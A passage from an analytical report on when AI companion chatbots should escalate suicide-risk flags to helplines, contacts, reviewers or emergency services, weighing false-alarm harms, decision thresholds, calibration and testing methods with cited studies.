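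A more serious worry is that someone who has been through a false alarm will say less next time. This is difficult to study, because a person who stops confiding leaves no record of what they would have said. Of the 99 people whom clinicians never reached in the Sona study, 55 talked to the chatbot again after the day of their first alert, and they had 546 further conversations between them. So an alert and some missed calls did not stop everyone from using the chatbot. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the alerts drove away any of the other 44. Continued use also doesn't show that people still mentioned suicide.

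Glasner and colleagues also interviewed seven participants who had set off alerts. They mostly liked hearing from a person, including some who felt they had not needed the call. The call surprised even those who remembered the notice that somebody might phone. One was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts' phone numbers to a stranger who had called unexpectedly. The interviewees were volunteers whom a clinician had reached, and each received a $50 gift card, so anyone who resented the call was probably less likely to take part.

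### When other people find out

The largest body of real-world evidence about mistaken alerts comes from American schools. Software such as Gaggle scans what students write on school accounts and alerts staff to possible self-harm, violence or other problems. It differs from an AI companion in that students did not choose it and it looks for much more than suicide risk. Still, its use in schools shows what happens when an automated flag reaches people with authority over the person flagged.

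*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the software Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in the schools of Lawrence, Kansas. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, which puts the positive predictive value at a little over a third. Over 200 of the incidents came from homework, and one student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Officials also credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but nobody outside the district has checked this claim.

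Some of these false alarms do little harm. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle flagged about 10% of the district's students in a year in Vancouver, Washington, and that a school counsellor there welcomed the chance to meet students she might not otherwise have known. Others do serious harm. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that Gaggle had flagged. According to the family's lawsuit, officers strip-searched her, and she could not talk to her parents until the next day. A flag for suicide would seldom lead to the same result, because her case involved an apparent threat of violence, which state law required the school to report.

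An alert also creates a record that can leak. New West Record reports that when reporters asked Vancouver's schools what Gaggle had flagged, officials accidentally sent them links to screenshots that weren't password-protected. In some of the screenshots, students described suicide attempts. A company whose staff review conversations about suicide would hold many more such records.

Adults who nominate a contact have more control than these students, but their choice can go out of date. One of Ajmani's respondents, who was having problems with their boyfriend, wrote, "I don't have any support besides my boyfriend". If that person had nominated him before the problems began, an alert would have told him about the crisis in the middle of them. Holly Wilcox, a suicide-prevention researcher whom NPR interviewed, says that a contact who declines the invitation could add to the user's stress.

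An alert may also deepen the feeling of being a burden that made someone confide in a chatbot. Varadarajan and colleagues cite a theory in which the belief that others would be better off without you contributes to the wish to die. The man who wrote letters to his family already holds this belief, and a midnight visit from his brother may save his life. But someone who holds the same belief and is in no danger may take such a visit as proof of being a burden. There is no good estimate of how often alerts have either effect.

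### Police visits and involuntary admission

There seems to be very little research on how people fare after a crisis line or a chatbot company sends the police. The Sona study includes a single case. After the participant with concrete plans declined a safety assessment and their emergency contact could not be reached, the clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Local police visited the participant, who denied any suicidal intent and did not go to hospital.

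It is hard to say whether that visit was a false alarm. The participant may have felt better by then, or may have told the police whatever would make them leave. The Koko trial found that fear of the police puts people off seeking help, so each unwanted visit could make other users who hear about it less honest.

A visit can also lead to hospital. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led the authorities to use a state law 72 times to have a child examined against their will, or about once for every seven alerts. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. The district has not published in how many of the 72 cases the child was in danger.

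The best evidence on what involuntary admission does to people comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) covers 16,630 adults whom emergency doctors assessed for the first time after someone, such as a relative or police officer, reported them as a danger. The doctors admitted 78% of them, initially for up to five days.

Comparing the people whom doctors admitted with those they released would be misleading, because doctors try to admit the people in most danger. The researchers instead used the fact that doctors differ. Those near the strict end admitted 93% of the people they assessed, and those near the lenient end admitted 64%. Each doctor took the next urgent case on a list, so which doctor a person saw was largely a matter of luck. The effect of admission is then roughly:

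effect of admission = difference in outcomes between strict and lenient doctors' patients ÷ difference in their admission rates

If strict doctors admit 29 percentage points more of their patients than lenient doctors do, and their patients' death rate is 0.29 percentage points higher, then each extra admission raises that patient's risk of death by an average of 0.29 ÷ 29, or one percentage point. This result applies only to patients whom some doctors would admit and others would release. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that these patients made up about 43% of the sample.

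| Within three months, judgement-call cases | If released | If admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Admission seems to have nearly doubled both of the dangers it was meant to prevent. Emanuel and colleagues found that it also reduced employment and earnings, and that more patients who had not recently used a homeless shelter went on to use one. It made no meaningful difference to whether patients later got outpatient treatment or took their medication.

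The writer Freddie deBoer disputes the finding in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He argues that the people whom doctors admitted may have been sicker to begin with, and that suicide, overdose and violent crime are too rare in the data to support such conclusions. The first objection largely doesn't apply, because the study compares people by which doctor they happened to see, and patients' recorded characteristics were not significantly related to how strict their doctor was. It would still hold if strict doctors got patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show.

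The point about rare outcomes is stronger. On this estimate, admitting all of the roughly 7,150 judgement-call patients instead of releasing them all would mean about 72 more deaths, so a modest error in the count could change the result substantially. The findings are also preliminary, come from one county, and combine suicides with overdoses. Emanuel and colleagues cite two other studies that give the findings some support. A Californian study of people treated for self-harm found no clear evidence that admission lowered the risk of suicide, and the other study found that patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later.

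The comparison leaves out people in obvious and immediate danger, because every doctor would admit them, so it does not show that admission harms them. But someone whom a chatbot flags by mistake, and whom the police then take to hospital, is likely to be either a person doctors might disagree about or one every doctor would release. The study may understate the harm of such a mistake. The people whom doctors released had usually also come to hospital with the police, so the comparison excludes any harm from the police visit itself.

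### Crowded helplines and tired reviewers

False alarms also harm people who never set one off. Suppose a crisis line can answer 1,000 calls a night and normally gets 950. If chatbots send it another 100 callers, 50 people won't get through. If those 50 are random, about 45 of them will be people who would have called anyway and would have been answered without the extra calls. If most of the new callers did not need a counsellor, the false alarms will have caused missed cases among the other callers.

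A large chatbot could plausibly produce numbers like these. If one in 20 of the people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week contacted a helpline, that would be over 50,000 contacts a week. Naming a helpline puts less strain on it than a warm transfer does, because most people who see a number don't call, whereas every transfer takes up a counsellor's time.

Reviewers can run short of attention as well as time. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully to alarms when most of them turn out to be false, and hospital staff know it well from bedside monitors. The Sona study gives an idea of what reviewers would face. Clinicians completed 71 standard assessments of 53 people after alerts:

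| Result of the assessment | Number |
|---|---|
| No recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt | 30 |
| Recent thoughts or a past attempt, but no thoughts of suicide at that moment | 40 |
| Thoughts of suicide at that moment | 1 |

Of the 71 alarms, 30 were false if the hand-over step was a conversation with a clinician, and 70 were false if it was an emergency visit. A reviewer looking for people who needed an ambulance would have to stay attentive through dozens of cases to find one.

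Sona's clinicians did keep up with their alerts. They documented what happened after every one, and the software kept reminding them until they did. But they had only 284 alerts in the second phase. On a set of test conversations, Sona's classifier wrongly flagged just two of the 309 that contained no sign of crisis. At that rate, a million ordinary conversations would produce about 6,500 false alerts.

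Because of alarm fatigue, a more sensitive system can help fewer people. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 users needed a hand-over, and the test flagged 16 of them along with 98 others. If reviewers confirm 95% of the correct flags, about 15 people get help. Suppose the company lowers the threshold, so that the test flags 18 of the 20 but also twice as many people who don't need help. If the extra work tires the reviewers and they confirm only 80% of the correct flags, about 14 people get help. These confirmation rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own, for instance by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue.

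### Why asking is the cheapest step

Asking about suicide does not seem to put the idea into someone's head, although many people fear it will. Researchers have tested this repeatedly. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled the results of 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by medical care.) The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental-health research, describes another meta-analysis, by Blades and colleagues, which found that taking part in suicide research often helped people, particularly adolescents.

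Asking about suicidal thoughts frequently also seems to be safe, which matters for a companion that someone uses every night. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, patients answered questions about their suicidal thoughts repeatedly for four weeks. On average, their thoughts did not get worse, and they became slightly less severe over the first two weeks. A few patients gave negative feedback, so the questions may have upset some people despite the average result. Repeated screening was not linked to harm even in children aged 8 to 12, according to The Mental Elf's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*.

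A question can also prevent more serious mistakes. Most of Sona's alerts came from a single item on the PHQ-9, which covers any thought of being better off dead in the past two weeks. When clinicians then asked 53 of the people flagged more detailed questions, only one reported current thoughts of suicide. A companion could ask some of those questions before involving anyone else. The novelist who pasted in an overdose scene would lose a few seconds, and a user in danger would have a chance to say so.

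This evidence comes from studies in which people mostly answered researchers or clinicians. Users who think a "yes" will lead to a phone call or a police visit may deny that there is any danger, which makes their answer less reliable but doesn't make the question harmful. The companion should therefore tell users what will happen if they say yes.

### Benefits and harms of each step

The table includes involuntary admission because an emergency call can lead to it, although a chatbot company cannot itself admit anyone.

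| Step | Benefit when right | Harm when wrong | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about suicide | Shows which further step fits, if the user answers honestly | Brief discomfort for a few people | Fairly strong that asking is safe; little of it concerns chatbots |
| Name a helpline | Less distress for those who call | Annoyance, a habit of ignoring the number, busier lines | Limited on benefit, weak on harm |
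| Urge contact with someone trusted | Support from a person who knows the user | Pressure to confide in someone who may be part of the problem | Weak: surveys and personal accounts |
| Pass to a human reviewer or clinician | A trained person can correct the flag and offer help | Lost privacy, possible later silence, tired reviewers | Weak: one study with no comparison group |
| Alert a relative, friend or school | Somebody nearby can check on the person | Exposure, conflict, a record that can leak | Moderate on how often school alerts are mistaken, weak on the harm they do |
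| Call emergency services | May prevent a death when danger is immediate | Fear, less honesty later, possible admission | Very weak: individual cases |
| Involuntary admission | Protection for people in clear danger | Lost work and housing, and perhaps more deaths in borderline cases | Moderate on harm in borderline cases: one natural experiment, still preliminary |

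## Where to set the threshold

Each step on the ladder needs its own escalation threshold. A short calculation can set it, but people must first judge how much a correct hand-over helps and how much a needless one harms, because no algorithm can make those judgements.

### Weighing benefit against harm

Let B be the benefit of taking a hand-over step for someone who needs it, compared with not taking it, and let C be the harm of taking it for someone who doesn't. B and C must be in the same unit, which could be years of healthy life or just a rough score. If r is the estimated probability that the user needs the step, then on average:

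value of acting = r × B − (1 − r) × C

Doing nothing counts as zero on this scale. So acting is better whenever r × B is larger than (1 − r) × C, which rearranges to:

act when r > C ÷ (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose a company judges that alerting a trusted contact helps a user in danger four times as much as it harms a user who is safe. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. If naming a helpline helps 99 times as much as it harms, its threshold is 1%. If an emergency call helps a user in danger as much as it harms a safe one, its threshold is 50%.

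These ratios are illustrative because there is too little evidence on harms to estimate real ones. But every threshold implies a ratio, even if the company hasn't considered it. Setting a system to alert a contact only when the alert is at least 90% likely to be correct implies that a needless alert does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good.

B should include the chance that the step achieves nothing. If half of all contacts don't see the alert in time, the benefit in the example falls from 4 to 2, and the threshold rises from 20% to 33% if the harm of a needless alert stays the same. A less effective step therefore needs stronger evidence, which may seem backwards to a company that wants to make up for a weak response by using it more often.

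The right threshold also varies between people. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) suggest, for example, that a clinician might set a higher threshold for psychiatric referral or admission if a patient has a lot of social support. An AI companion could ask adult users in advance how sure it should be before it contacts anyone, since they know best how much an unnecessary alert would harm them.

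### One test on a million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users in a week, and 1,500 of them need human help. That is 0.15%, the share OpenAI estimated for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that the chatbot's test for identifying these users has 99% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity, as Verily's filter did on simulated messages. These figures are optimistic because those messages were mostly easy to judge.

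| | Need help | Do not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,485 | 7,988 | 9,473 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 990,512 | 990,527 |

The PPV is 1,485 ÷ 9,473, or 15.7%. Whether that is good enough depends on what the company does with the flags, and net benefit is a way to work it out:

net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives (correct flags), FP the number of false positives (false alarms), n the number of people and p the threshold for the step. The last term, p ÷ (1 − p), equals C ÷ B and is the fraction of a correct hand-over that each false alarm cancels out. It takes 99 false alarms to cancel out one correct hand-over at a 1% threshold, but only four at 20%.

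If the step is naming a helpline, with a threshold of 1%, the net benefit per million users is 1,485 − 7,988 ÷ 99, or 1,404. Acting on every flag then does as much good as correctly handing over 1,404 people with no false alarms. If the step is alerting a contact, with a threshold of 20%, the net benefit is 1,485 − 7,988 ÷ 4, or −512, so the company would do less harm by switching the alerts off. The net benefit is zero when the threshold equals the PPV of 15.7%, so acting on every flag does more good than harm for any step with a threshold below that.

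A company could also skip the test and take the step for every user. At a 1% threshold, this would have a net benefit of −8,586, which is far worse than doing nothing. It would beat the test only at thresholds below about 0.0015%, the share of unflagged users who need help. A small, permanent link to crisis services in the app's menu might be harmless enough to justify a threshold that low.

These results depend heavily on specificity. With the rates Verily's filter achieved on its harder set of messages (98.2% sensitivity and 85.9% specificity), the chatbot would flag about 140,800 people by mistake, and the PPV would fall to 1%. At the same threshold, the net benefit of naming a helpline would drop from 1,404 to about 51, so doing so would be barely worthwhile.

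*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to real patients with a similar base rate. The patients were people in New South Wales who had been prescribed methadone or a similar drug for opioid dependence, and about 0.16% of them harmed themselves or died by suicide each month. At a threshold of 0.15%, a machine-learning model flagged about 5,160 of 28,000 people a month and caught 69% of those events. Its net benefit was 98 per 100,000 people, compared with 31 for screening everyone.

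Fewer than 1% of the people flagged harmed themselves or died by suicide that month, but the model still compared favourably because a threshold of 0.15% accepts 666 needless screenings to find one such person. Jones and colleagues describe this ratio as a clinical judgement. Someone who thought screening more burdensome would choose a higher threshold and might reach a different conclusion. The researchers had also used some records from the same year to build the model, so the results may slightly overstate its performance.

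### What a human reviewer changes

Suppose that a reviewer checks all 9,473 flags and correctly judges 90% of the people who need help and 90% of those who don't. The reviewer confirms about 1,337 of the correct flags and 799 of the mistaken ones, so the PPV rises from 15.7% to about 63%. But the reviewer also dismisses about 149 people who needed help, in addition to the 15 whom the test missed.

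| Threshold for the step | False alarms that cancel one correct hand-over | Net benefit, all flags | Net benefit, confirmed flags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1,404 | 1,328 |
| 5% | 19 | 1,065 | 1,294 |
| 20% | 4 | −512 | 1,137 |
| 50% | 1 | −6,503 | 538 |
| 80% | 0.25 | −30,467 | −1,859 |

Having a reviewer check flags first makes alerting a contact useful rather than harmful. Delaying the helpline number for review does slightly more harm than good, because about 2% of the people whose flags the reviewer dismisses do need help, and showing the number is worthwhile above a 1% chance of need. The chatbot should therefore show the number immediately and leave only the more intrusive steps to the reviewer. A company that considers a mistaken emergency call four times as bad as a correct one is good should call only if the call is more than 80% likely to be correct. Confirmed flags don't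 meet that threshold, so the company would need more evidence.

The table leaves out the lost privacy of the 7,988 people flagged by mistake and the cost of reviewing the flags. For every million users, reviews at ten minutes per flag would take about 1,580 hours a week, which is enough work for 40 full-time staff. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports that health system leaders choose thresholds partly by how many patients their services can handle. A chatbot company may have to do the same, but if it raises the threshold because it has too few reviewers, it is choosing the threshold to fit its budget rather than to balance harm and benefit for users.

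### How false alarms add up

The example above tests each person once a week. A filter that checks every message has many more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m messages is:

1 − (1 − f)^m

A user who talks to a chatbot most nights could easily send 500 messages in two months. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message, the chance of at least one false alarm in that time is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. At 0.8%, the rate of Verily's filter on the simulated messages, the chance is 98%. To keep the chance to 5%, the filter could raise only about one false alarm per 10,000 messages.

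Real errors are not independent. A novelist writing about a suicide may set off the filter repeatedly, while someone who uses the chatbot for recipes never does. If all the false alarms fell on a tenth of users, at a rate of 1% per message, about 10% of users would have at least one in 500 messages, instead of 39%, but those users would average five each.

A filter also has several chances to catch a real crisis if a person sends several messages that reveal danger. If it catches half of such messages and a person sends five, it will catch at least one 97% of the time, again assuming independence. A company could therefore accept lower sensitivity per message in return for fewer false alarms, but the filter would then miss more people who hint at suicide only once.

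A company should limit false alarms per user per month and decide in advance how to treat repeated flags. In the Australian study, only about 450 of the 5,160 people flagged in a typical month had not been flagged the month before. Most of a reviewer's queue could likewise be people who have been flagged before, and the reviewer would mainly need to check whether anything has changed.

### The dispute over low predictive values

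Researchers disagree about whether tools with a low PPV should guide care. Spittal and colleagues think the models they reviewed are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They estimate that the PPV would be clinically useful only if the likelihood ratio were at least 50 in a group where 6.5% have the outcome each year, or at least 20 in a group where 16% do. They warn that services that use these models to allocate intensive help will mostly give it to the wrong people.

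The test in the million-user example would fail this standard because the base rate is only 0.15%, even though its likelihood ratio is 124. It would still clearly be worth using to decide who sees a helpline number.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel object to this kind of standard. They argue that nobody can judge a PPV without knowing what happens to the people flagged, and that a low PPV may not matter if the consequences are harmless and the help has other benefits. Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*. Their model picked out the 5% of American veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals who were at highest risk, and only 1.2% of them died by suicide within a year. But patients like these also have more suicide attempts, fatal accidents and return visits to hospital. Intensive support might prevent some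 of those too, so counting only suicides would make B too small.

The arithmetic supports Fazel and Kessler's general point, but positive predictive value (PPV) still matters. Acting on every flag is worthwhile if and only if the PPV is above the threshold for that step, so it is a mistake to require the same PPV for every step.

Spittal and colleagues' case is stronger for the patients they mainly have in mind. Of 1,000 people who leave hospital after self-harm, about 160 will harm themselves again within a year. A model with the pooled accuracy they found (46% sensitivity and 95% specificity) would flag about 74 of the 160, along with 42 others. For a treatment with a 5% threshold, the net benefit of treating only those flagged would be about 71, compared with 116 for treating everyone. Using the model would have a higher net benefit only for treatments burdensome or scarce enough to have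 a threshold above roughly 10%. So it can be right both to offer a cheap talking treatment to all these patients and to use a model to ration something more intensive.

Only about one or two in every 1,000 users of a company's chatbot need to be handed over to human care in a given week. The company cannot offer everyone a counsellor, so it has to choose which users to offer one.

A more recent round of this dispute is about OxSATS, a tool that estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm. Cockburn and Large (2025), in *A clinician's guide to probabilistic suicide risk prediction tools*, point out that if a service acts at a risk of 2%, the tool's sensitivity is 43%, so it misses more than half of suicides. Fazel, Runeson and two colleagues, who were all part of the team that developed OxSATS, reply in *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools* that sensitivity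 is 82% at the tool's main cut-off, and that they do not recommend a fixed cut-off. Both figures can be correct, because they are for different cut-offs.

Cockburn and Large also raise a problem that better accuracy would not solve. They describe a hypothetical 13-year-old girl who has taken an overdose with suicidal intent, and OxSATS put her risk of suicide within a year at 0.0%. They fear that a busy service would use such a score to turn her away. *The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models* replies that this would misuse the tool, because a low risk of suicide does not mean that someone needs no care. The reply is fair, but it also shows that the choice of which outcome to predict matters as much as the threshold. In the rule above, r is the probability that the user needs a particular step. A companion that estimated only the probability of suicide would never refer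 the woman who is sleeping badly and missing work, however low the company set its threshold.

There is more agreement about the most intrusive steps. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* concludes that the positive predictive value of suicide prediction models is too low to rely on them for coercive measures such as involuntary admission, but that they may still be useful for low-risk help.

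### What cost-effectiveness studies require

Health economists have worked out thresholds for some kinds of help. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski, Kessler and colleagues simulated American adults with a family doctor to find how accurate a model must be for acting on its flags to be cost-effective. They counted help as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year.

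| Help for people flagged | Yearly healthcare cost per person | Assumed reduction in attempts | PPV needed for suicide attempts | PPV needed for suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% | 0.15% |

At 95% specificity, the model would need a sensitivity of 17% for the calls and 36% for the therapy. Several existing models do better. When Ross and colleagues halved the assumed risk of suicide in the population, the PPV needed for the calls hardly changed, but the required sensitivity doubled to 34%. This fits the threshold rule. The certainty a service needs depends on the help it offers, but when the outcome is rarer, a test must be more accurate to reach that certainty.

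Spittal and colleagues object that a model with 17% sensitivity misses most of the people who will attempt suicide, many of whom could have benefited from the same help. This is a serious problem if the service would otherwise have helped everyone, or if staff treat an unflagged patient as safe, but it matters less if nobody would otherwise get a call.

The example chatbot's PPV of 15.7% can't be compared directly with the required 0.8%, because the first is the share of flagged users who need help now and the second is the share who will attempt suicide within a year. Ignoring the few attempts among people flagged by mistake, the chatbot would meet the requirement only if about one in 20 correctly flagged users attempted suicide within a year. Nobody seems to know whether the rate among chatbot users is that high.

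The help would also have to reach people and work as well as the study assumed. In the simulation, 99.4% of people offered follow-up calls accepted them, but clinicians in the Sona study never reached 99 of the 172 people who had set off alerts. With 50% uptake, the PPV needed for the calls rises to 1.2%, and if the calls prevent half as many attempts, it rises to 1.6%. Most of the evidence that such help works comes from patients in emergency departments, often after a suicide attempt, and Ross and colleagues did not include harms such as stigma. They concluded that their results strongly support pilot studies but are too uncertain to guide large-scale use.

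The figures therefore do not apply to chatbots, but they show that cheap, effective help can justify many false alarms. Giving a helpline number costs even less than follow-up calls, but there is no comparable evidence that it prevents suicide attempts.

Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues (2022) found an even more favourable result in *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness*. OxMIS estimates the risk of suicide within a year for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The researchers modelled what would happen if English services gave extra care to patients above a 1% risk. In their model, the tool saved £599 per patient compared with clinicians' judgement alone and slightly improved quality of life.

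Nearly all of the saving follows from two assumptions. Botchway and colleagues assumed that clinicians would put 50% of patients on intensive management, at £1,615 each, and that the tool would select only 25%, which saves about £404 per patient. They also assumed that the tool would take ten minutes, cost £57 and replace a £253 assessment, which saves another £196. The gain in quality of life comes mainly from sparing patients the side effects of treatment, not from preventing suicides. The researchers acknowledge that little is known about how clinicians judge risk without a tool, so the 50% is close to a guess. Seena Fazel, who led the development of OxMIS, is a co-author.

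We can infer little about chatbots from this result. In the model, OxMIS saves money by reducing the number of people who get extra care. Most users of an AI companion currently get none, so flagging a user would add work for somebody.

### Making the estimate match reality

The threshold rule works only if the estimated risk is about right. If a system estimates a 20% risk for each user in a group but only 2% of them need help, even a carefully chosen threshold of 20% will produce mostly needless alerts. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens, and Fazel and colleagues call it the most important measure of predictive performance for tools that give probabilities.

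A model calibrated on one population can be poorly calibrated for another. OxSATS was built on Swedish data from 2008 to 2012. Cockburn and Large note that Sweden's suicide rate in 2012 was nearly twice the UK's, so they expect the tool to overestimate the risk of most British patients, especially women.

If only the base rate has changed, a simple correction is enough:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of needing help among real users ÷ odds of needing help in the original data)

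Developers often build and test chatbot classifiers on data in which half the messages show a crisis, so the scores overstate the risk on a platform where crises are rare. If such a classifier is well calibrated on its own data and gives a message a 90% risk, the stated odds are 9 to 1. On a platform where 0.15% of users need help, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.0015, which is a probability of 1.3%. A stated 99% becomes 13%. The crisis banner described earlier, which appears at a score of 0.7, would appear at a risk of about 0.35%. That threshold might be reasonable for a banner but far too low for an alert.

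Jones and colleagues had to make this kind of correction. Self-harm was so rare that they built their model on data with extra cases, then adjusted its estimates to match the true rate. The adjustment lowered one patient's estimated risk from 91% to 48%.

The correction assumes that people who need help write the same way in both settings, and so do people who don't. If they write differently, the company needs to compare predictions with outcomes among its own users and fit a new line:

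corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Changing a shifts all the estimates up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. A b below 1 corrects a model whose estimates are too extreme. *Developing and validating a prediction model of adolescent major depressive disorder* reports that, after this kind of recalibration, the model had a higher net benefit than offering help to all the adolescents at every threshold the researchers examined.

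The same study shows why a PPV is a poor estimate of risk for someone who only just crosses the threshold. About 10% of adolescents with an estimated risk of at least 5% developed depression, but that figure is an average that includes people far above the threshold. A company's alerts could do good overall while the lowest-scoring fifth of them do harm, and the company would see this only by evaluating the alerts separately by risk band.

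Setting the threshold takes a lot of labelled conversations. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only one or two who need help, so a company would have to label a much larger share of the high-scoring conversations, then weight the results to reflect how common those conversations are. It would also have to choose whose labels to use, since clinicians disagree about severity.

### Whether to use a language model's stated confidence

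Developers would be mistaken to compare a threshold directly with a language model's own estimate of how likely a user is to need human help. If the model outputs "80%", nothing guarantees that eight in ten users given that figure need human help. The figure is plausible text, and it may not reflect how few of the platform's users need such help.

A model's stated confidence that a user needs a hand-over may still be useful for ranking users, even if the percentages are wrong. Suppose clinicians label a large sample of conversations and find that 6% of the users the model rated at 80% needed a hand-over, compared with 1% of those it rated at 40%. The model's percentages are far too high, but they rank the two groups correctly, so the company can treat "80%" as 6% and "40%" as 1%. If 3% of each group had needed a hand-over, recalibration wouldn't help, because the model's confidence would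 carry no information about who needs one.

The developer would also have to check that the answer is stable, by asking several times and making small changes that should not matter. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when researchers added normal blood test results to the description of a suicidal patient. A score that changes this easily may be right on average but badly wrong for an individual. An update to the model or its instructions could change what "80%" means, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison after each update.

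### When to ask another question first

Asking the user a question is worthwhile when the answer could move the estimate across the threshold and so change what the system does. Otherwise, the question only adds delay.

Suppose the chatbot in the example asks all 9,473 flagged users directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. Of those who need help, 80% say yes, and so do 5% of the others, perhaps because they misunderstand the question.

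| Answer | Need help | Do not need it | Share who need help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,188 | 399 | 75% |
| No, or no answer | 297 | 7,589 | 3.8% |

With a 20% threshold, whether to alert a contact should depend on the user's answer to the question. Alerting contacts for everyone flagged has a net benefit of −512, while alerting them only for users who say yes has a net benefit of 1,088. That is nearly as good as the human reviewer's 1,137, and no stranger has to read anyone's conversation. The helpline's threshold is 1%, and 3.8% of users who say no or don't answer need help, so the chatbot should give the number in the same message as the question.

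The result depends on honest answers. If fear of an alert leads only 40% of those in need to admit to suicidal thoughts, the net benefit of the alerts falls from 1,088 to 494, and the share of people in need among those who answer no or don't answer rises to 10.5%. A company that makes its alerts more intrusive may therefore make its question less useful.

Silence should not count as a "no" either. Someone who stops replying after being asked may be making dinner or may be in danger, and the right response depends on how high the estimated risk was before the question. That estimate was already fairly high for the man who has written a letter to each member of his family, so his silence would not be reassuring.

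## How to test a threshold before and after release

Most of the accuracy figures for AI companions come from messages that researchers or language models wrote. Before a company relies on such figures to set a threshold, and again after release, it can run five kinds of test. The list goes from the weakest evidence to the strongest, and the stronger tests generally cost more and take longer:

1. Compare the system's flags with clinicians' labels on a set of conversations.
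2. Repeat the comparison on conversations from another source, which nobody used to build the system.
3. Run the system silently on live conversations, recording its flags without acting on them.
4. Follow up users to find out what happened to them.
5. Randomly assign users to different hand-over policies and compare the results.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of software for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends much the same order. Most published tests of AI companions have stopped at comparing the system with clinicians' labels.

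### Clinicians' labels and fresh data

Comparing a system's output with clinicians' labels shows whether it recognises what they do. The test is quick enough to repeat before every release. However, clinicians disagree about severity, and a test set in which half the messages show a crisis can make a system look better than it is.

The result also depends on whether the labels describe the user's risk or the AI's response to it. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested ASTRA, a monitor that checks whole conversations between a user and an AI therapist, on 100 conversations written by clinicians. ASTRA found every conversation in which the user showed thoughts of self-harm, though there were so few that its true sensitivity could be as low as 84%. It caught only 74% of the conversations in which the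 AI therapist responded badly to such thoughts. A company that used a monitor like this to check its hand-overs would miss about a quarter of the failures.

New data can show whether the patterns a system learned hold beyond the examples used to build it. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* describes a suicide-risk model built on 9.6 million American mental-health visits up to 2014. One common statistical method used the original data to estimate that the model would have an AUC of 0.88 on future visits, but the AUC was 0.81 on 3.75 million visits from 2015 to 2017. Two other methods gave closer estimates of 0.83 and 0.85.

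The later visits came from the same seven health systems, but the share with a depression questionnaire on file from the previous year had risen from 13.5% to 43.3%. Chatbot users' slang and habits may change faster than these records did.

A change in the source of the messages can matter even more. Verily's filter wrongly flagged a far larger share of harmless messages in its second dataset, which came from a different source, than in its first.

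### Running a system silently

*AI as an intervention* defines a silent run as running a model in the background without influencing anyone's decisions. A chatbot company could keep using its existing threshold while recording which users a new one would have flagged. It would learn how many flags to expect each day, how many are right, and whether the estimated risks match what happens on its own platform.

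Once a company acts on its flags, a successful hand-over can look like a false alarm, because a user who gets help in time may never go on to harm themselves. A silent run also avoids this problem.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, an American hospital system, has tested a suicide-risk model this way. From 2019, the model scored patients at the start of routine visits without alerting clinicians, according to *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*. Researchers then compared the scores with suicidal thoughts and attempts over the following 7 to 180 days. They also used the scores to estimate how many alerts to expect in a trial they were planning.

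The closest published equivalent for an AI companion is the study of Ash that Insel described, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). It used a language model as a judge to check each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's own classifier missed 80 real cases, which is at least about 15% of the total even if all 456 flagged conversations it did catch were also real. Ash's chat model nearly always gave crisis resources anyway.

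Some of the real conversations would have been hard to invent for a benchmark. One user had made up a private code of shapes and colours, in which black meant thinking about it intensely and red meant being about to act. The chat model detected the code when the user later wrote in it, but the classifier did not.

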